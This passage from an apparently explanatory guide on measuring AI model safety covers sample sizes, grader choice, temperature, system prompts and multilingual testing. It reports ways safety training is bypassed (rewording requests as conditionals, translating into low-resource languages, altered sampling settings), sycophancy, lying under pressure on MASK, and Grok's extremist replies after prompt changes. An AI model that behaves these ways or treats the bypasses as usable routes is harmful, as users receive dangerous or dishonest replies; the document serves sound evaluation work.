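The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 replies per arm, while distinguishing 10% from 20% takes only about 200. Many safety datasets have a few hundred prompts, so a single pass through one can't reliably detect an increase from 1% to 2%.

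With 2,300 replies for each of the 1,080 combinations, the developer would need about 2.5 million replies. The 20-run design needs far fewer because each language appears in four runs. At 580 replies per run, every language gets 2,320, and the whole test takes 11,600. This is enough to compare languages on average across the other settings, but each combination tested has only 580 replies. Five languages also allow ten pairwise comparisons, which raises the chance of a false alarm. Deciding beforehand to compare each language only with English would help, as would using a stricter significance level.

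The formula treats replies as independent, so they should come from different test items where possible. Sampling one prompt repeatedly gives little information about other prompts.

Pairing can reduce the cost. The tester sends the same items under both conditions and looks only at those whose outcome changes. If $b$ is the share of items that fail only under the new condition and $c$ is the share that fail only under the old one, the number of items needed is roughly

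$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(b+c)}{(b-c)^2}$$

For the same rise from 1% to 2%, if every item that failed before still fails, then $b$ is 0.01, $c$ is 0, and about 780 items are enough. If failures under the two conditions are unrelated, the number goes back up to about 2,300. Real cases probably fall between these two, so pairing is worth doing whenever the same items make sense under both conditions.

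A non-significant result doesn't establish that a condition makes no difference, which is what testers often hope to find. Suppose 5 of 500 English replies and 8 of 500 Spanish replies are harmful. The difference is not significant, but the 90% interval for the Spanish rate minus the English rate runs from about −0.6 to +1.8 percentage points, so the Spanish rate could still be considerably higher.

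To claim "no important difference", the tester should set an equivalence margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore, before running the test. They can claim equivalence at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. When both true rates are 1%, 80% power requires about 1,700 replies per arm for a margin of one percentage point and about 6,800 for half a point.

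The right margin depends on the deployment. At 100,000 chats a month with one reply each, a margin of one percentage point allows up to 1,000 extra harmful replies a month, which is probably too many for a pharmacy.

### Keeping the grader fixed

These calculations assume that the grader stays the same in both arms. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, shows that changing only the grader's prompt can badly distort a comparison. Zhang collected replies from six models to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the same replies using 12 prompts, all containing the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending only on the prompt.

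The prompts differed in whether they asked the grader to check each claim separately or give one overall verdict, and in whether they gave it an expert persona. But much of the variation came from rewording alone, with DeepSeek's rate moving by up to 20.1 points among prompts with the same structure and framing. A tester who scored a baseline with one wording of the grading prompt and a new system prompt with another could report a 20-point effect even if the model's replies were identical.

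No simple correction would fix this, because the grader's wording affected the models differently. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points. In one pair of prompts, switching from claim-by-claim checks to an overall verdict raised DeepSeek's rate from 21.1% to 31.8% but lowered MiniMax M2's from 4.2% to 0.5%. The effect also depended on the subject of the request. Rates changed by 39.6 points for copyright requests but not at all for harassment, so a test with more copyright items would be more sensitive to the grader's wording.

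Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which wording is most accurate. It does show that a tester should fix the grader's exact model, prompt, settings and parser before starting, and save every reply so they can regrade both arms if the grader has to change later.

A fixed grader can still be wrong more often in one arm than in the other. For example, it might miss dangerous advice in Hindi that it would catch in English. People should therefore check a random sample of replies from each arm without knowing the grader's verdicts. Broadwater and Broadwater did a blind check like this on 200 replies from their two models, although only one author did the labelling. The grader's verdicts matched the human labels on 80% of the replies, and it caught 76% of the failures.

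Grading errors make a difference between two arms harder to detect, even when they are equally common in both. Suppose a grader catches 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. True harmful-reply rates of 1% and 2% would be measured as about 1.75% and 2.5%, and telling them apart would take about 5,800 replies per arm, compared with 2,300 if the grader made no errors.

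## Testing temperature and repeated runs

A model can give different replies to the same prompt, so a model that passes a safety test on one run may fail it on the next. Temperature controls much of this variation, though some remains even at temperature 0.

### How temperature changes the odds

The software makes each token's probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $z$ is the model's score for the token and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose a pharmacy customer asks about a second dose of ibuprofen, and the first word of the reply can only be "Ask", "Yes" or "Take", with scores of 3, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which total 23.8, so "Ask" has a probability of 20.1/23.8, or 84%.

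| Temperature | "Ask" | "Yes" | "Take" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |

The words stay in the same order of likelihood, but their odds change a lot. "Take" is about 17 times rarer at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1, so a tester would need about 17 times as many runs to see it equally often. The first word matters because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it. A reply that starts with "Ask" will probably send the customer to a pharmacist, while one that starts with "Take" will probably give a dose.

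Top-p can remove a word entirely. With top-p at 0.9, the software keeps only the most likely words, stopping once their probabilities add up to at least 90%. At temperature 1, that leaves only "Ask" and "Yes", so "Take" would never appear, however many times the tester ran the prompt.

Some current models don't let customers change sampling settings such as temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 rejects any request with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from requests unless reasoning is off, and reasoning can't be turned off on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. An Opus 5 customer therefore knows that their application runs at the default temperature, but not whether Anthropic's harmful-request test did, because the system card doesn't give the test's temperature.

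### Why temperature 0 can still give different replies

The formula would divide by zero at $T = 0$. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that software usually handles this setting separately and takes the most likely token at every step. In theory, the same prompt should then always get the same reply.

Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different replies to the same prompt, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Different batch sizes can make the code add numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the score of each possible next token. If two tokens are almost tied, that can change which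 one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, demonstrates this with the open model Qwen3-235B. The lab asked it about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab switched to code in which batch size doesn't affect the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical.

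The replacement code is slower. In the lab's speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a case in which adding one request that required identical replies cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this is why providers mostly limit such code to debugging and verification. Software for serving models has begun to adopt such code, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). A tester can check whether a particular service gives identical replies by sending the same prompt 20 times at temperature 0, preferably at different times of day. Fixing the random seed won't solve the problem, because the seed doesn't affect rounding.

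Rounding probably matters most for borderline requests. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that these numerical effects are negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that is almost certain to refuse should therefore keep refusing.

### How often refusals change between runs

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often models' refusals change when the same request is repeated, using 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks and four small open models. The study first appeared in December 2025, and the figures here come from its October 2026 revision. Larsen sent each request to each model five times at each of four temperatures, with no system prompt, which produced 70,080 replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request "flips" if a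 model's five replies to it at one temperature don't all get the same label.

| Requests that flipped | Average | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 7.8% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Temperature 0.3 | 13.9% | 12.7% | 9.9% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 16.8% | 17.2% | 11.3% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 19.4% | 23.6% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

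Many flips were only between refusal and partial compliance. Across all 20 replies to each request, 24.9% of requests flipped, but this fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1.0 (3.0% of replies), possibly because the replies were less coherent. So a higher temperature made these models less consistent, but it doesn't seem to have made them more harmful on average.

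The grader, Claude, caused some of the flips at temperature 0. In at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips, the five replies were identical but Claude gave them different labels. Larsen had left the grader at its default temperature. Grading identical replies only once would avoid this error.

Larsen also estimated how often a single run misjudges a request, but only for Llama 3.1 8B. The label of a single reply differed from the most common label among all 20 replies for about 7.5% of requests. When temperature was held fixed, the disagreement was 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at 1.0. Larsen recommends at least three samples per request, which gave 95% agreement. In the revised abstract, the recommended number depends on temperature: one sample at 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when combining temperatures.

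Three samples may be enough to find a model's usual response, but they are too few to find rare harmful ones. If a model fails on a prompt 10% of the time, three runs have a 27% chance of showing a failure. By Larsen's standard, a request that the model fully complied with in 9 of 20 replies could still count as safe.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

A prompt that fails with probability $p$ passes $n$ independent tries with probability $(1-p)^n$, so a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 tries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 313 harmful requests sent to five open models. The requests used no jailbreaks (wording designed to bypass a model's safety training). The paper compares one reply per request, generated by always taking the most likely token,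 with 10,000 replies per request at temperature 1.

| Requests with at least one harmful reply | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo 3 is newer than all four models in Larsen's study, but all the models discussed here are small compared with leading commercial models. Larsen warns that larger models may behave differently.

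Grading errors can inflate counts like these. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm for 63% of requests. Such errors are probably not the main explanation here, since Olmo 3 reached only 17.9% with the same grader. But the grader may make more mistakes on some models than on others, so the flagged replies are worth checking by hand.

A test with no failures still leaves room for a substantial failure rate. The upper 95% bound on the rate after $n$ independent runs without a failure is

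$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 runs the bound is about 1%, which allows up to 10,000 failures in a million comparable uses. Lowering the bound to 10 failures in a million would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

The bound applies only to what the tester sampled. Running one prompt 300 times gives a bound for that prompt, whereas running 300 prompts once each gives a bound for the average user request, provided the prompts are a random sample of what users ask. Running 60 prompts five times each falls between these cases. In the extreme case where each prompt always passes or always fails, the repeats add no information, and the bound for the average request is about 5%, the same as for 60 runs.

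### Forecasting failures from a small sample

Angell and colleagues also propose a cheaper way to estimate how often one prompt fails. They alter the model's internal calculations so that it produces harmful replies more often, then correct for the alteration. If $p(x)$ is the original model's probability of writing reply $x$, $q(x)$ is the altered model's, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ replies is

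$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is 0.1/500, or 1 in 5,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition. But it requires access to the weights, so a pharmacy chain that uses a commercial model through an API can't use it. The estimate also applies only to one exact prompt, and paraphrasing the prompt sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude.

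Users will also send riskier prompts than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how risky the worst of them will be. They estimate a failure probability for each test prompt and look at the riskiest ones. Let $Q(n)$ be the failure probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. They found that, for large $n$, it roughly follows

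$$\ln\frac{1}{Q(n)} = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants, which they estimate from the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

Suppose one prompt in 100 fails at least 0.01% of the time, and one in 1,000 fails at least 0.1% of the time. The negative natural log of the failure rate falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies it by 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 5.18 and then 3.89. Converted back to failure rates, these values predict that one prompt in 10,000 will fail at least 0.56% of the time, and one in 100,000 at least 2% of the time.

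Jones and colleagues used results from 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They used Claude models from 2024, and most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. They also tested a case closer to ordinary use, in which they gave the models system prompts for assistants in areas such as sales and medicine, then asked multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. In that case, their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average.

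The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. A forecast from the pharmacy's summer chats might fail in flu season, when customers ask different questions. The method also assumes that more extreme prompts will follow the pattern shown by the ten riskiest test prompts. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, so a forecast for billions of requests would be much more speculative.

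### Common mistakes

Reporting the best of several runs makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose each of 500 prompts fails 2% of the time. A developer that runs the test five times and publishes the lowest failure rate will typically report about 1.3%. Publishing the average and the range would avoid this. Picking the best run is fine for showing that a model can do something, as long as the report gives the number of attempts.

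An average can also hide prompts that sometimes fail. Broadwater and Broadwater ran 5,694 prompts on Qwen 2.5 7B five times each at temperature 0.2, then 150 times each in a separate test. The share of unsafe replies barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe reply rose from 771 to 1,554. A tester with a limited number of runs should therefore use more prompts to estimate the average rate, or repeat each prompt more often to find which ones fail. Reports should give both figures and the number of runs per prompt, because the count of failing prompts rises with repetition.

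It also helps to choose carefully which prompts to repeat. Among the prompts that had passed all five runs, Broadwater and Broadwater picked the 10% closest in meaning to prompts that had failed. These included 24% of the failing prompts that the first five runs had missed, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice.

Testing at a temperature that applications don't use is an old problem. In 2023, Huang, Gupta and colleagues described how changing the generation settings could jailbreak the open models of the time. The effect of temperature depends on what the tester measures. Wang and colleagues found no significant change in average accuracy when they varied it, but the flip rate Larsen measured for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 17.2% at 0.7. If the pharmacy's assistant runs at 0.7, a test at 0 would make its refusals look more consistent than they will be for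 customers. If customers can choose the temperature, the developer should test at the default and at the highest setting they can select.

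## Testing the system prompt and the wording of requests

Developers often test models with no system prompt, but most applications have one. The provider writes the prompt for its own chat app, and whoever builds a product on the API writes the prompt for that product. A pharmacy chain's prompt, for example, might be a page long and cover the assistant's name and tone, what it may say about medicines, and when it should send a customer to a pharmacist.

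An instruction in a system prompt makes a behaviour more or less likely but can't guarantee it, because the prompt only changes the scores of possible next tokens. Training teaches models to give the system prompt extra weight, but evaluators still have to run tests to find out how much an instruction changes a model's behaviour.

Anthropic runs some of its evaluations without a system prompt to get a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies. An empty system prompt also gives every model the same starting point. But the results don't show how the model behaves in the provider's chat app or in most of the products that other companies build.

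### The same model with and without Anthropic's prompt

Anthropic reports many safety results twice, once for the API with no system prompt and once for its chat app, claude.ai, with a near-final version of the app's prompt. The figures below come from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September 2026. The production filters were off in both setups.

| Model | Harmful replies, API | Harmful replies, claude.ai | Legitimate requests refused, API | Legitimate requests refused, claude.ai |
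|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

On the API, Fable 5.1 helped with about one harmful request in 19, the worst result of the four. On claude.ai it helped with about one in 213, practically tied for the best. Someone choosing between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 would reach opposite conclusions from the API and claude.ai results. The comparison between the two is cleanest for Fable 5.1 because its reasoning is always on. Opus 5's API figure mixes replies with and without reasoning, so the system prompt may not explain all of the difference between its two results.

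Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 on the API, mostly because of its replies to requests about illegal substances. In one case it declined to name an injection dose, then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades these replies strictly, and many that it flagged discouraged drug use.

The system prompt matters more for some subjects than for others. In Anthropic's multi-turn test of election misuse, Opus 5 behaved appropriately in 91% of conversations both through the API and on claude.ai. In a test of political requests, the prompt changed which of two Sonnet versions scored higher. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view less often than Sonnet 5 through the API (41.4% against 45.7%) but more often on claude.ai (60.2% against 52.9%). The claude.ai prompt includes an instruction to engage even-handedly across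 viewpoints, and the newer model's score rose more with that prompt.

A system prompt can also make up for a weakness in a new model. Through the API, Opus 5.5 replied harmlessly to 95.64% of single messages that could reinforce disordered eating, compared with 96.89% for Opus 5. On claude.ai, which uses a system prompt, the difference was within the margin of error.

The chat app's system prompt also changes. The Opus 5 card reports that Fable 5 gave harmful replies to 1.49% of harmful requests on claude.ai, while the later Fable 5.1 card reports 0.46% for the same model. Both cards give 3.06% for the API. A newer system prompt may be the cause, because routine evaluation updates, Anthropic's usual explanation for such differences, would probably have changed the API figure too.

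Opus 5's prompt has changed since the model launched in July. The version in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, lists Fable 5.2 among the available models, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out the same day. The updated product list may be the only change, but the published claude.ai score was measured with an earlier prompt.

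### What a developer without that prompt gets

Before releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic found that the model handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic wrote that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with this and some child-safety problems, and that it was working on them in training for future releases. Developers using the API got the model without those updates. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, the next version, Fable 5.1, still responded appropriately only 60% of the time through the API, compared with 94% on claude.ai.

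For Opus 5, Anthropic says it added instructions to the prompt telling the model not to name methods of suicide or self-harm, not to suggest substitutes that involve physical discomfort, to keep replies concise where appropriate and to make clear that it can't diagnose mental health conditions. The prompt also directs people with eating disorders to a working helpline instead of a discontinued one. Anthropic encourages API developers to add comparable safeguards. Its production safeguards may catch some failures on the API, but developers shouldn't assume that they replace the missing instructions.

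The missing instructions reduce harmful replies but make the model refuse more legitimate questions. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant runs on Fable 5.1 and receives 100,000 questions on sensitive subjects, of which 1,000 are harmful. At the rates in the table, without a system prompt it would give about 53 harmful replies and refuse no legitimate questions. With Anthropic's prompt, it would give about 5 harmful replies and refuse roughly 340 legitimate questions. Neither forecast will match the pharmacy's results exactly, because the pharmacy will use its own prompt and its customers ask different questions from those in the test.

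Copying the claude.ai prompt is a reasonable start, but the copy needs testing because copied prompts barely narrowed the average gap in Wang and colleagues' study. Much of the prompt is also unrelated to safety. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that the prompt for Fable 5.1 had gained an instruction to keep responses brief. That may suit a chat app, but it could lead the model to omit a warning from an answer about medicines. Anthropic also restricts claude.ai to adults, while a pharmacy's website may have teenage users.

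### How prompt changes altered Grok in 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X when users tag it. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts, review changes more strictly and monitor the bot around the clock.

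A worse failure followed in July. The Guardian reported that Grok had praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments in replies to users. In an apology on 12 July, xAI blamed a software update that had accidentally restored old instructions for 16 hours. It said the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

xAI then tested variations of the instructions to find the lines responsible. It identified three. One told Grok to speak bluntly and not be afraid of offending politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. None of them mentions Jews or Hitler. According to xAI, the old code made Grok susceptible to the posts around it, including extremist ones.

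A test that combined this prompt with neutral questions could easily have missed the problem, because the failure depended on both the instructions and the posts. Testing xAI's published prompt might not have caught it either, since the old instructions came in through separate code. This explanation comes from xAI, and outsiders couldn't rerun its experiments. Musk said at the time that Grok had been too eager to please its users, which fits the instruction to reflect their tone.

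### Questions, statements and commands

The user's wording can also affect a reply. The UK AI Security Institute measured sycophancy when users phrased the same underlying claim in different ways. Replies to questions showed almost none, while replies to other phrasings scored 24 percentage points higher on the scale used by the language-model graders. Among those phrasings, plain statements produced the least sycophancy, "I believe" produced more, and "I am convinced" produced the most.

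*Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers*, in Science in Parliament, reports that the study used 440 prompt variations and tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all now superseded. The article misreads the result as a 24% reduction in "agreement bias". If questions score close to zero for sycophancy, rephrasing a statement as a question removes nearly all of the measured effect.

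Some of this gap is expected, because a question gives the model less of an opinion to agree with. In practice, some customers ask whether they can take ibuprofen with their tablets, while others say they're convinced it's fine. If the pharmacy tests only questions, it will probably underestimate how often the assistant goes along with a dangerous belief.

Grammar also affects refusals. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They started with 100 harmful requests, all phrased as commands, and had another model rewrite each in seven other forms, such as a question in the past tense or a conditional sentence. They sent every version ten times and counted a request as successful if any of the ten replies was harmful. The conditional form had the highest success rate for every model, exceeding that of commands by between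 15 points (Tulu-3 70B) and 71 points (Apertus 8B). In three of the eight model families, the larger model had the bigger increase.

Counting the worst of ten tries suits a study of persistent attackers, but it overstates the effect for someone who asks once. For the small model Gemma 2 2B, the largest increase was 60 points with ten tries but 24 points with a single reply at temperature 0. An increase of 24 points is still large for a harmless-looking difference in grammar. The study didn't include leading commercial models, so it can't show the size of the effect for them.

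Klerings and colleagues also looked for the cause. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal states detected harmful intent about equally well in every form, with an accuracy of around 70%, but that information didn't always lead to a refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers amplified an internal feature associated with commands. The model then refused every harmful request that it had previously answered in another form, compared with 18% on average when they amplified random features. Amplifying the command feature also made the model refuse about half or more of the harmless requests that it had previously answered in those forms.

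They traced this to training data in which commands were heavily over-represented. Training on more varied grammar cut the worst-case success rate from 85% to 8%.

Together, the two studies suggest that the usual wording of a test can flatter a model in two ways. Questions make it look less sycophantic, and commands make its refusals look more reliable. (The required answer format, such as multiple choice or free text, can matter too.)

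### Choosing prompts to test

Five kinds of system prompt cover most of what a tester needs to know. These are versions for the pharmacy.

| System prompt | The pharmacy's version | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | No text | Whether published API results hold, and what happens if the prompt fails to load |
| Provider's own | The current claude.ai prompt | How much the provider's instructions help |
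| Typical application | The chain's real prompt, with store details filled in | How often failures will occur in use |
| High-pressure | The real prompt plus "resolve every question without involving staff" | What a careless business rule could do |
| Persona | The real prompt plus a chatty character who matches the customer's tone | Whether style instructions affect safety |

A developer whose model will go into many products needs several typical system prompts, which it can get from its customers (with permission) or from public collections such as *Prompts in the Wild*. Five system prompts and four wordings of a request (a command, a question, a conditional and a confident statement) give 20 combinations, few enough to run in full. If a model writes the rewordings, a person should check that each is still the same request.

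Only the typical prompt can support a claim about how often failures occur in normal use. The high-pressure prompt is still worth running, because newer models don't always do better under pressure. Anthropic uses a public test called MASK to check whether a model will say something it believes is false when a user or its instructions push it to. On this test, Sonnet 5.5 stuck to its beliefs less often than the older Sonnet 5.

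Testing only prompts the provider wrote can easily mislead evaluators. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic changed the claude.ai prompt to address failures its own testers had found. If it then reran similar tests, any improvement would partly reflect how well the new instructions fit those tests. The pharmacy could make the same mistake by editing its prompt until every test question passed. It should set some questions aside until the prompt is final.

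A small test can also detect the benefit of safety instructions but miss the wrongful refusals they cause. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting Fable 5.1's drop in harmful replies from 5.33% to 0.47% takes about 180 replies under each prompt, but detecting the rise in wrongful refusals from 0% to 0.34% takes about 2,300. A pharmacy that sent 200 harmful and 200 legitimate questions under each prompt would probably conclude that the instructions had made the assistant safer without making it refuse more legitimate questions.

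The tester can find out which instruction caused a change by removing one line at a time and rerunning the same questions. For a prompt like Grok's, the tester would also need to remove lines in pairs and include some hostile posts for the model to answer.

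## Testing languages other than English

Translating a request changes its wording far more than rephrasing it does, and a model's safety training may only partly carry over to the new language. Developers train a model to refuse using example requests and good replies, many of them in English. The model will also refuse a harmful request in Hindi if it processes the Hindi much like the English. That is less likely for low-resource languages, which have little text for training. Even in a well-covered language, people may phrase harmful requests in ways that don't resemble the English examples. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) notes that Arabic speakers may refer to mental health only implicitly or by euphemism.

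Filters and graders are often language models too, so they can have the same weakness. In a language where a model gives more harmful replies, the grader may also miss more of them.

### What recent tests found

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4 would answer harmful requests it refused in English if they were translated into languages such as Zulu. The gap between English and other languages is much smaller in newer models, at least for straightforward requests in widely spoken languages. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives separate results for seven languages, three of which appear here.

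| Model | Harmful replies, English | Harmful replies, Korean | Legitimate requests refused, English | Legitimate requests refused, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.42% | 2.98% | 0.04% | 0.13% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.52% | 0.37% | 0.20% | 1.47% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.90% | 0.29% | 0.35% | 1.03% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61% | 0.69% | 0.21% | 0.94% |

Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the four models, gave harmful replies about twice as often in Korean, its worst language, as in English. Opus 4.6 gave them most often in English, out of the seven languages tested. But all four models refused legitimate requests roughly three to seven times as often in Hindi as in English. A tester who measured only harmful replies would have missed this more consistent difference.

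These requests were fairly easy. Anthropic also ran a harder set, only in English, with harmful requests that were less explicit and legitimate requests with elaborate justifications. Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.5% of the harder legitimate requests, compared with 0.04% of the ordinary English ones. Readers of the card can't tell how the model would have handled the harder requests in Hindi.

The later cards for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 combine results across languages. The February breakdown by language is a poor substitute because the test has changed since. Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.38% in its own card and 97.71% in Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5. The gaps between languages may well have stayed small, though. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the April card for Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences between languages after Anthropic added requests about illegal drugs to the test.

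The unanswered Spanish questions in the midterm election study suggest that a product can perform much worse in another language than in English, even when the gap in the underlying model is small.

The network of government institutes that compared scores for Llama has also tested a wider range of languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The models are old by now, since Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* already described the exercise in February 2025. Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. On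 privacy, however, English scored 8 to 14 points below the best other language.

"Acceptable" meant both safe and relevant, so some of the gap may reflect the model's poor language skills rather than harmful advice. Gibberish was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. Testers should label such replies separately, as the institutes began to do during the exercise, because counting them as safe would inflate the model's safety score in the languages it handles worst.

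Models can also fail at similar overall rates in two languages but on different prompts. The models failed on some prompts only in English and on about as many only in Cantonese, so the two rates were close. Fixing the English failures would not necessarily have fixed the Cantonese ones.

### Dialects of Arabic

Arabic speakers mostly write formal texts in Modern Standard Arabic and chat in a regional dialect. Abdelnasser and colleagues tested three Arabic-focused models and the multilingual Qwen 3.8 27B on both, at temperature 0. Their benchmark, which first appeared in March 2026 and was revised in September, has 8,270 harmful prompts, each in standard Arabic and five dialects. The rates below weight 11 categories of harm equally.

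| Model | Harmful replies, standard Arabic | Harmful replies, dialects | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | 6.6% on average | −0.8 (±0.9) |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | 12.9% on average | +1.5 (±1.1) |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 25.4% on average | +3.9 (±1.2) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1.3% | 3.4–5.9%, depending on dialect | +2.0 to +4.6 |

A test in standard Arabic would have estimated ALLaM's average rate of harmful replies fairly well but missed most of Qwen's harmful replies. The results would not have shown which model's rate was misleading, since Qwen had by far the lowest rate in standard Arabic.

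In a sample of replies from the three Arabic-focused models, 98.5% were in standard Arabic, even though most of the prompts were in dialect. Since the grader was given much the same kind of Arabic throughout, the changes for these models are less likely to have come from its errors in grading dialect. The benchmark has no English version, so it can't show whether any of the models is safer in English.

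### Writing the test items

Translated items let a tester send the same requests in every language and compare the results in pairs. Natively written items are closer to what people actually type, but any difference in results between a Spanish set and an English set may come from the requests themselves. It is usually worth using both, the translated items to compare languages and the native ones to estimate how often the model fails in each.

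Translation alone can create a difference in measured failure rates between languages, because a model used as a translator may refuse to translate the most harmful requests. Suppose a model fails on the same 50 of 1,000 requests in English and Spanish, but the translator refuses 20 requests, including 15 of those 50. The Spanish test would show 35 failures in 980, or 3.6%, compared with 5% in English. Removing the same 20 requests from the English set would make the comparison fair, though both rates would then be too low.

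Abdelnasser and colleagues report that one earlier Arabic dataset lost some of its prompts because a model refused to translate them. In their own work, 157 first attempts to translate prompts into dialect were refused, and they recovered all but two by retrying or switching to another model.

A translator can also soften a request without refusing it. Counting items won't detect this, so native speakers need to compare the two versions. In an audit of 120 Egyptian Arabic translations, native speakers gave average scores of 4.98 out of 5 for preserving the harmful intent and 4.59 for sounding authentically Egyptian. The same checks are still under way for the other four dialects. Karnak's largest increase, 5.1 points, was in Lebanese Arabic, one of those four, so some of it could come from the translation.

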